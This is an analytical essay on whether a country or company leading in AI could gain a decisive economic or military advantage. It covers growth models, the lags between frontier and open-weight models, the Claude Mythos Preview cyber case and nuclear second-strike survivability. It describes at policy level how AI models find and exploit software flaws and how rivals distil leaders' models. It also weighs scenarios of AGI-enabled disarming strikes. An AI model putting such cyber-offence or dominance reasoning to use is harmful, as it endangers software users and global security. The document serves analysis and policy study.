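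Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether it would make that effort, and whether the spread of technology would keep an American-led bloc below 90 per cent of world output. He thinks a single company is less likely than a country to succeed, though he doesn't rule it out.

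### Three gaps that feed one another

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma of RAND tries to work out when diffusion would shrink the lead and when the lead would grow. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower cannot restore the balance. Such an advantage would give the leader far more resources, but Sytsma does not claim that the leader could use them to coerce anyone.

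*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post introducing the report of the same name, explains why similar AI models don't guarantee similar economies. DeepSeek-R1 appeared to match the best American models in January 2025, but a country's economic output also depends on how widely it uses its models and how much hardware it builds to run them.

Sytsma models two blocs and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap compares how good their AI is, the deployment gap compares how widely their economies use it, and the hardware gap compares how much capacity they have to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of zero means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

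When the initial head start has ended and hardware is plentiful, the technology gap x and the deployment gap z change as follows:

dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

If λx is negative, the technology gap tends to close as the follower copies and catches up. If λz is negative, the deployment gap tends to close too. β and ρ measure effects that favour the leader. β measures how strongly wider use improves the AI by producing data and experience, and ρ measures how strongly improvements in the AI encourage wider use.

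Even with both λs negative, the lead grows if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. If the technology gap is held fixed, the deployment gap settles at ρ/|λz| times the technology gap. The deployment gap then adds β times its own size to the technology gap each year, while copying removes |λx| times the technology gap, so the lead grows if the addition is larger than the loss.

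Sytsma's own examples produce different results.

| Example | β × ρ | λx × λz | Result with plentiful hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall, where AI stops improving much | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | −0.25 × −0.25 = 0.0625 | Lead disappears |
| Stable gap | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | −0.15 × −0.15 = 0.0225 | Lead grows |
| Development flywheel | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | −0.2 × −0.2 = 0.04 | Lead grows quickly |

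The name "stable gap" makes sense only when chips and data centres are scarce. The leader then wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, so what it learns depends on its hardware gap. That gap grows as the leader invests part of its extra income, at a rate μ, and shrinks at a rate λh as the follower builds its own capacity. Under this hardware limit, with fast investment, the lead grows if β × μ is greater than λx × (λh + μ). In the stable-gap example the two sides are 0.01 and 0.015, so the lead fades very slowly. In the flywheel example they are 0.09 and 0.02, so the lead still grows. By Sytsma's equations, the hardware limit cuts its long-run growth from 70 per cent a year to about 15 per cent.

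Scarce hardware can therefore help either side. It slows the leader, but a rich leader can buy its way past the shortage faster than a poor follower can. Slow investment in other kinds of capital, such as ordinary factories, delays the growth of the income gap but doesn't affect whether the gap grows when AI hardware is plentiful.

A positive λx is a much stronger assumption than the flywheel. It means better AI widens the technology gap directly, however much the follower copies and however few people use the AI. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. In Kokotajlo's example of two secretive projects that both double their ideas every year, the leader always has twice as many ideas, so λx would be zero. Some sharing between them would make it negative. λx is positive only if being ahead raises the leader's percentage rate of improvement by more than copying raises the follower's.

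### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader begins with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it gains in technology, deployment and hardware for reasons outside the model. Investment responds quickly to differences in productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the rest.

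In 20 to 24 per cent of the runs in each group, the two blocs converge. In the others, the lead is self-reinforcing, though it often grows slowly. Sytsma separately counts the runs in which the leader's income reaches a hundred times the follower's by year 20. If the two began with equal incomes, the leader's would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that ratio. The leader could then spend a tenth of its income on AI hardware, and that would be ten times the follower's entire annual income.

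| Head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but has almost no effect on whether the two sides converge, because in the equations the head start sets the lead's initial size and the feedback determines whether it grows.

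Some of these head starts are very large. In an average draw, the technology and deployment gaps would each reach 1 after 24 months, even without feedback or copying. With fast investment, the leader's income would then be about seven times the follower's. People usually imagine a much closer race in a gradual takeoff, so the three-month rows represent that scenario better.

Altogether, 2,024 runs reach the 100-fold gap, and 96 per cent of these have a positive λx. The other 82 reach it without an intelligence explosion. In 80 of them the leader pulls ahead by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in the other two it does so through the development flywheel alone.

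The runs with an intelligence explosion take about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap, and the others generally take longer. Extreme gaps are rare in Sytsma's simulations without an explosion, though he rightly says that one is not strictly necessary.

The overall percentages depend heavily on how often he assumes an explosion. He draws λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62 per cent of the draws are positive, which implies roughly 2,500 runs with an explosion and 1,500 without. The 100-fold gap appears in about 78 per cent of the runs with an explosion and between 5 and 6 per cent of the runs without one. More than half of the runs without an explosion converge.

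Someone who thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that λx is positive, and accepts the other ranges, should expect a 100-fold gap in about 24 per cent of cases. At a 10 per cent chance, the figure is about 13 per cent. Sytsma's average across all the runs is higher, at 51 per cent, mostly because of a range he chose to explore possibilities.

He bases the lower end of the range on evidence about how quickly research loses its value, but the upper end has no historical precedent. For that, he assumes that automated research makes AI software improve four times as fast, that half of this improvement matters for overall technology, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying by others. The result, about 0.5, is how much the technology gap would widen in one year. It equals λx only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. So the upper end is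 a rough guess, and the evidence for β and ρ is even thinner.

"Divergence" in these results includes some very small leads. In about 28 per cent of all runs, the lead is self-reinforcing but falls short of the 100-fold gap, and the leader's average income after 20 years is only about 1.3 times the follower's. A 30 per cent advantage would be valuable, but it wouldn't leave the follower helpless. Many countries today have neighbours that are more than 30 per cent richer than they are.

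Sytsma also assumes that copying keeps the same proportional strength as the gap grows. He notes that if followers copied harder when they were further behind, a gap that grows without limit in his model could instead level off at some very large size. The model leaves out alliances and most of the effects of trade, on which much of Davidson's argument depends. But it also leaves out sudden breakthroughs, which could give a leader a larger advantage than the model's smooth equations allow.

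### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma then takes the runs that reached a 100-fold gap and lets the follower respond when the leader's income is five times the follower's. One response, full-stack denial, combines restrictions on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's research and hardware construction. The other, ecosystem containment, tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on platform access. The table gives the share of runs in which each response prevents a 100-fold gap by year 20.

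| Response | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

During an explosion, when strong denial fails to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delays it by only about 1.3 years on average. Earlier action works better, and strong denial succeeds about a quarter of the time if the follower begins while the gap is still small. Without an explosion, strong denial delays the 100-fold gap by about seven years, so a late response can still be worthwhile.

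The responses do poorly during an explosion partly because they are small. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.50, so in most of these runs the technology gap would still be self-reinforcing. A response that stopped the leader's research would do much better, but the model doesn't include one. The high success rates in the other column come from only about 80 runs.

The model also doesn't account for whether the follower could carry out its policy. To stop the world from selling chips to the leader, a country with a fifth of the leader's income would need to control something the leader can't replace, or have allies that do. Timing therefore matters even more than it does in the simulations, because a follower would probably have more allies, and more to offer them, before the leader was five times as rich.

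### What if deployment takes decades?

Davidson and Sytsma both assume that a country can turn better AI into more output fairly quickly. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think this is the slow part. The essay *Lab vs. Life* quotes their prediction that transformative effects on the economy and society "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)".

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it, such as an editor that helps people write software. A few people adopt the products early, and much later everyone else changes how they live and work to benefit from them. He sees a large gap between models and products, because a test of a model's abilities doesn't show whether a product built on it will be useful.

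Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, an article on their paper, gives the example of a poorly performing system that the medical software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the article, many organisations still use decades-old statistical methods. Safety rules, regulators and the complexity of real workplaces limit how fast they can change.

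Nomura and Tatsumi (2026), in *AI Deployment and Productivity*, make a similar argument about firms. They think firms mainly lack the ability to fit AI into their production, and that access to the best models matters less. Firms may at first spend much of what they gain from AI on adapting to it, and official statistics may miss some of these costs.

If this is right, a leader might have much better AI for years without becoming much richer. In Davidson's equation, slow deployment means a lower k. Halving k makes growth take twice as long, so the leader in the earlier example would reach three times the follower's size in year 20 instead of year 10, and 11 times in year 36 instead of year 18. Rivals would have twice as long to copy the technology, form a bloc or build their own factories.

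In the RAND model, slow deployment mostly means a lower ρ. The flywheel in Sytsma's example is so strong that, with plentiful hardware, the lead would start to shrink only if ρ fell from 0.9 to below about 0.044. But 0.9 was only an illustration. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about hospitals, banks and government offices, the true value could be close to zero for a long time.

A lower ρ would not stop a self-reinforcing technology gap. The model also assumes that better technology raises income immediately, at whatever level of use the economy has already reached. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because an existing product doesn't improve when a laboratory builds a better AI model. Someone has to put the new AI model into the product, test it and persuade customers to trust it.

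The argument that deployment will be slow is weaker for AGI than for existing AI, because AGI could do much of the work of adoption itself. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this to remove the limits on how fast AI spreads, and they reject the whole idea of AI as a coming superintelligence.

The view that AI is a normal technology doesn't depend on AI models being poor. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes it as strange that readers took more interest in the essay presenting this view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, because one product is little evidence of the path AI will take. An excellent model likewise wouldn't refute the view. Better evidence against it would be a country whose hospitals, factories and public offices reorganised around AI within a few years.

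Slow deployment by the leader would also not protect a follower that deployed even more slowly. Some uses need very few adopters, so a government could use an advanced system for cyberattacks or weapons research long before most of its companies had learned to use it.

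## How long do leads in AI last today?

The head starts in Sytsma's simulations ranged from three months to two years. The gaps between today's best AI models are near the short end of that range or below it, from a few weeks between American companies to six or seven months between the United States and China. These gaps are measured only for models that outsiders can test, and a laboratory may have a better model that it keeps private.

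### How long a model or a company stays in front

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 16 more models had taken the lead by June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

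Seven weeks is a low estimate, partly because the method counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Scores also change slightly when the index adds new tests. In mid-2026 GPT-5.5 Pro was still slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but a later edition of the index puts Fable 5 first.

A new model can also take the lead from another model by the same company. In Epoch AI's later edition, seven OpenAI models held the lead between them for all but 23 days of the year from 10 June 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for the other 23 days. Globaia, which charts the same index, finds that the record has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4's release, or about once every three or four months.

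OpenAI was first for most of a year without getting far ahead. When its GPT-5.2 Pro regained the lead from Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, it scored only two points more, which is seven or eight weeks of progress at the recent rate of about 14 points a year for the best score. By November 2026 the two highest-scoring models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

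### Open-weight models and China

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can download and run it. How long these open-weight models take to match closed ones is a good guide to how soon a leader's technology reaches everyone else. Epoch AI estimates this lag with its general index, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a similar index from the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers only cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, as does *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones.

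| Comparison | Measured by | Data | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, general ability | Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight GLM-5.2 behind closed, general ability | yaroslavvb | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, cyber skills | AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, cyber skills | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
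| Chinese behind American, general ability | Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |

The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. If the open-weight model has to score higher than the earlier leading model, the lag rises to six months. The average difference in scores was eight points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

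All of these lags measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now, whereas a clock-time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this lead is a forecast, because it depends on how much computing power, talent and help from AI the follower will have. The lag and the lead are equal only if the follower takes as long to make the same progress as the leader did.

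AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short cyber tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on a simulated network called The Last Ones. A full attack on that network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so success on them doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

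Through most of 2025 the Institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so open-weight models seem to be catching up on cyber skills. But the models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when two closed models made some of the largest jumps the Institute has seen. The Institute warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat those jumps. The October estimate in the table is for a newer model, GLM-5.3, and uses different tests, so we can't tell from it whether the gap has widened again.

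Followers can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost the Institute's testers an estimated $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. A leader may therefore lose its extra profit on a given level of ability soon after a rival reaches that level. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that competition from followers has begun to matter commercially. They say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

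Every model that has led the general index since 2023 has been American. Mid-2026 scores fit China's average lag of seven months fairly well. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, one of the strongest Chinese models, came out on 19 May with 153.2 points, about the same as the 153.4 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached six months earlier. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is largely the gap between Chinese and American models measured differently.

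State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites a much stronger claim from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, disagrees at least on cyber skills, where it found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. They may disagree partly about what counts as a small gap, since a follower can be close on a leaderboard and still be half a year behind.

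Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public tests. The best current estimate of the American lead in released models is therefore six or seven months, which is more likely too short than too long.

### How a lead leaks

A follower can learn a lot from what a leader publishes. A paper may give the whole method, and even a product announcement can reveal that an approach works, as OpenAI's graph for o1 did. The follower then avoids many of the failed experiments that the leader ran.

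A follower can also copy much of the behaviour of the leader's model without access to its weights, using a technique called distillation. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this to American models on a large scale, and says they have stayed close through distillation and by exploiting loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and would benefit from tighter rules, so its account needs independent support. But distillation is practical wherever a company sells access to its model and cannot reliably detect which customers are copying it.

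When a company hires a researcher from a competitor, it may learn which ideas failed there and why, even if the researcher brings no documents. Stealing a model's weights can close a gap in software at once, but it doesn't close a gap in chips.

### How companies and countries keep a lead

American companies have far more computing power than their Chinese rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Zhipu AI, which is now called Z.ai and makes the GLM models, was only four to seven months behind on the British cyber tests. Copying a known result is evidently much cheaper than achieving it first.

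Test scores don't measure the hardware gap in Sytsma's model, which is the difference in how much AI each side can run. The largest known projects give a rough idea of its size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

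The United States tries to preserve this gap through export controls. Epoch AI thinks the controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce chips in the huge numbers that leading models require. Chinese chips also have unreliable and poorly documented software, so Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. Such controls still work after a follower has copied the leader's ideas, but they give the follower a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

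Secrecy and restricted access protect the model itself. A company that publishes nothing gives rivals fewer hints. One that limits a model to a few trusted customers makes distillation much harder, but it loses sales. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model in this way, mainly because it considered the model dangerous.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better than earlier ones at finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Twelve of these belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partnership for protecting important software. The company expected other developers to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills.

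OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview. A week later, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos had done so in 3 of 10, and no model before Mythos had finished. With ten attempts each, a difference of one success is very weak evidence that Mythos is more capable. Willison (2026) noted in *30th April 2026* that GPT-5.5 was already available to the public, unlike Mythos, although OpenAI restricted what the public version would do.

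The lead on that test lasted about two weeks. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early comparisons used an unfinished internal version of Mythos. The version Anthropic's partners received was much stronger. It completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Several of the tests were also too easy to distinguish between the best models.

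With newer and harder tests included, the same analysis puts the partners' version about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber skills (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The gap between the two models is therefore roughly four months of ordinary progress, though the intervals overlap. In *How good is Mythos?*, pointestimate had found Mythos at most a few weeks ahead of trend and essentially tied with GPT-5.5. That estimate relied on fewer tests, so the later one is probably better.

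Mythos was furthest ahead at writing exploits. Anthropic found that earlier models could rarely run code of their choice on a target, but Mythos often could, even with little information about the weakness. Its advantage in finding weaknesses is harder to judge. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought it was as good as elite security researchers, but Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the AI tools he had already used.

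Anthropic used its advantage for defence. It offered up to $100 million of free use of the model so that partners could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had similar AI. In June, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Some of that rise must be due to the money and attention put into searching, since earlier models could have found many of the same flaws.

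A government or company with worse intentions could have kept the flaws secret and used them. An unpublished vulnerability works until somebody else finds and fixes it, so a large collection of them could outlast the lead of the model that found them. But the collection would lose value quickly once rivals searched the same software with their own AI. The case is relevant to Kokotajlo's argument because a lead of a few months in one narrow skill might have done serious damage, though it was still far from the ability to disarm another country.

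The defenders' head start did not last long either. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had used repairs to Firefox to build working attacks for about $1,000 each. The repairs were public but had not yet reached users, so an attacker could work out a flaw from its repair and exploit it before users were protected.

### Leads inside laboratories

Public comparisons can also leave out models such as Mythos Preview. The general index's list of leaders goes from GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 to GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, without Mythos. The index can only score models that have enough public test results. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate of the lag may be too short, partly because leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

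Even when a company releases a model, it may have finished it some time earlier. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January, uses it privately, and releases it in June. If a rival finishes and releases an equal model in September, the public gap is three months, but the real gap is eight. If the rival also finished early and waited, the real gap is shorter than eight months. Outsiders don't have enough information to correct for these delays, but a developer that is behind and needs customers probably has less reason to wait.

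The private lead matters most for the first controllers of AGI. They could use an unreleased system for research, hacking or planning while everyone else compared older ones. Rivals could not distil a system they had no access to, so its secrets would leak mostly through staff and spies. But a company cannot hide a model from its own government as easily as from competitors. The White House reportedly urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos.

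### Is AI-driven research making leads longer?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, so the figure is not an independent measurement.

If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would take 74 per cent as long, making it about 35 per cent faster. The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check the results and experiments have to wait for chips. A rival six months behind might be where Anthropic was in February, with AI leading almost none of its research. Over the next six months, the leader would make about two months' more progress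 than it would have at the old pace. This would lengthen its clock-time lead only if the rival did not get the same speed-up on reaching the same stage, for example because it was short of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that better AI was not yet speeding up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, because AI can do a quarter of the research and make it considerably faster while each improvement still leads to a smaller one. In that case, people, money and chips have to keep increasing to maintain the pace.

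The published scores fit the more cautious view. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the general index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, with no visible acceleration. This is indirect evidence, because a point at the top of the scale may represent more progress than a point lower down. It is also weak evidence about the effect of Claude's work in August, because that work may not yet have produced a released model.

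Cyber skills have improved faster. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but it does not know whether this is a new trend. The gap it measured between open-weight and closed models shrank over roughly the same period, so faster progress by the leading models did not lengthen their lead.

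The other lags do not grow consistently either. The general lag of open-weight models averaged three months from 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, a small change for such a rough measure. If AI-driven research is lengthening leads, the effect is either too recent to appear in these comparisons or not visible outside the laboratories.

There is also reason to doubt how independently the best models can work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Those tasks differ from improving Claude at Anthropic, where people have built their tools and routines around the model. But even a laboratory whose AI leads a quarter of the research depends on its human researchers, and competitors can hire them.

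## Would nuclear weapons protect the countries that fall behind?

A country could be seven months or ten years behind in AI and still have missiles that would destroy the leader's cities. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces*, an annual estimate by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, puts their total at about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. About 4,012 of these were with operational forces, and more than 2,000 were on high alert. If those weapons still work after AGI arrives, the leader could become enormously rich and still be unable to give orders to its nuclear-armed rivals. If AGI makes the weapons useless, the leader could disarm those rivals and then demand almost anything.

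### Second-strike capability

A country has second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack to devastate the attacker in return. The size of the arsenal matters less than how hard it is to destroy. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

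*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a first strike would be worth the risk. Suppose the attacker has a probability π of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can retaliate. It gains a prize V if it succeeds, suffers damage D if it fails, and pays a fixed cost I either way. It breaks even when

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If we ignore I, an attack with a 5 per cent chance of success makes sense only if the prize is worth at least 19 times the damage from retaliation. At 50 per cent, the prize must at least equal the damage, and at 90 per cent, a prize worth a ninth of the damage is enough. The paper contrasts this standoff with a race to AGI, where it assumes the winner would dominate in every domain and the loser would have no second strike. Other researchers dispute whether AGI could put a nuclear power in that position.

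The threat of retaliation also limits what a stronger state can demand in peacetime. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. When two nuclear powers confront each other, the result depends less on which has the bigger economy or army than on which will accept a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can take steps that make such a war more likely without deliberately starting one, and it will usually accept more risk than its opponent if its territory or its government's survival is at stake.

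Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, ten times the gap Sytsma treated as extreme, yet they can't make North Korea do much that it doesn't want to do. North Korea is an imperfect example, because it was hard to coerce even before it had nuclear weapons, with artillery that can reach Seoul and long-standing support from China.

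### Why a disarming attack is so hard

A leader with AGI could try three ways to remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It could find and destroy all the weapons at once, disable the systems that transmit launch orders, or intercept the missiles that survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI would help with each but is unlikely to make a disarming attack reliable soon.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar hardly penetrates seawater, and the sea distorts sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor, but someone would have to build those sensors and place some in waters the defender controls. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one submarine could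 lose most of its large cities.

Finding missiles on trucks suits AI better, because it largely involves recognising patterns in more satellite images and intercepted signals than human analysts can study. But the defender can use camouflage and decoys, and move its launchers more often. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that after locating a launcher, an attacker must pass the location to its forces and hit the launcher before it moves, while doing the same to all the others.

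Winter-Levy is least certain about command systems, because AI is already making cyberattacks more powerful. Nuclear states protect these networks better than almost any others and have several independent ways to send an order. Some also prepare for losing their leaders. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if an attack destroys the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it ever became fully operational.

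Winter-Levy cites an estimate that an American missile defence system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Attackers can add decoys for much less than defenders pay for interceptors. AI might get better at telling warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data about the other side's decoys, and that side has a strong incentive to hide or falsify the data.

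The leader would also have to do all this at the same moment, and it could never rehearse on the real target, because a trial attack on a rival's command network would look like the start of a war. The leader could practise on a simulation, but only against the defences it already knew about. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and would risk a nuclear war on that belief.

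Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, doubts that AI would make the battlefield more transparent. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI may improve deception and act as a "fog of war machine". The follower could then protect its weapons with AI worse than the leader's, since creating false signals may be easier than seeing through all of them.

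The argument about rehearsal is strong, but it depends on the attacker's leaders being cautious. People sometimes trust a machine over their own judgment, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A government that had watched its AI make correct predictions for several years might come to trust its prediction about an attack that nobody had ever tried. The first controllers of AGI would probably have more experience of seeing an AI's predictions come true than anyone else.

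### Three survivors out of 300

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, three weapons will survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.97 per cent per weapon.

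Smaller arsenals are much easier to eliminate.

| Weapons | Average survivors at 99% | Chance that none survives at 99% | Chance that none survives at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6 | 55% | 94% |
| 300 | 3 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,500 | 15 | Almost zero | 22% |

North Korea may have about 60 assembled warheads, according to DW. China's arsenal may be heading toward roughly the size in the bottom row. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) projects that China will go from roughly 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cites a US government projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

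In practice, failures would be correlated. Weapons on the same submarine, for example, survive or sink together. If the 300 weapons were on ten submarines, 30 on each, and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of sinking each submarine, three weapons would still survive on average. But the chance that none survived would be about 90 per cent, and any failure would leave at least 30. In the extreme case, the fate of all the weapons depends on one event, such as whether a cyberattack blocks the launch order. The attacker then has a 99 per cent chance of complete success and a 1 per cent chance of facing all 300 weapons.

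So correlation makes a perfect attack more likely and a failed one much worse. It also limits how confident the attacker can be. Suppose the attack fails if the rival has found a way to fool the leader's sensors, and the leader is 80 per cent sure that the rival hasn't. The leader's chance of complete success is then at most 80 per cent, however accurate its weapons are. More computing power won't raise that limit unless it helps the leader discover what it has missed.

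Experts also disagree about whether an attack has to be perfect. Most academic specialists think a few surviving weapons are enough to deter, since no political gain is worth several destroyed cities. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the optimistic end of this range, where even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. American policy has long followed damage limitation instead, the idea that losing twenty cities is much worse than losing two. A leader who thought this way might attack, or threaten to, with a success rate that most academics would consider far too low.

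### Lieber and Press on vulnerable arsenals

*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argues that nuclear arsenals were becoming easier to destroy well before today's AI. Countries protect their weapons by putting them in hardened silos and bunkers, hiding them, and having many of them. More accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, better sensors are making weapons harder to hide, and reductions after the Cold War left fewer weapons to destroy.

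In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 the chance was about 90 per cent, according to the Belfer Center's research summary *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. Even so, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact, and firing two at each would leave about two. The defender might also launch its missiles before the warheads arrived.

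Hiding has become less reliable too. The American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, and sensors and data processing have improved greatly since then. At times during the Cold War, the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy agrees that the United States was unusually good at tracking them between the 1960s and the 1980s, when Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But he thinks it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

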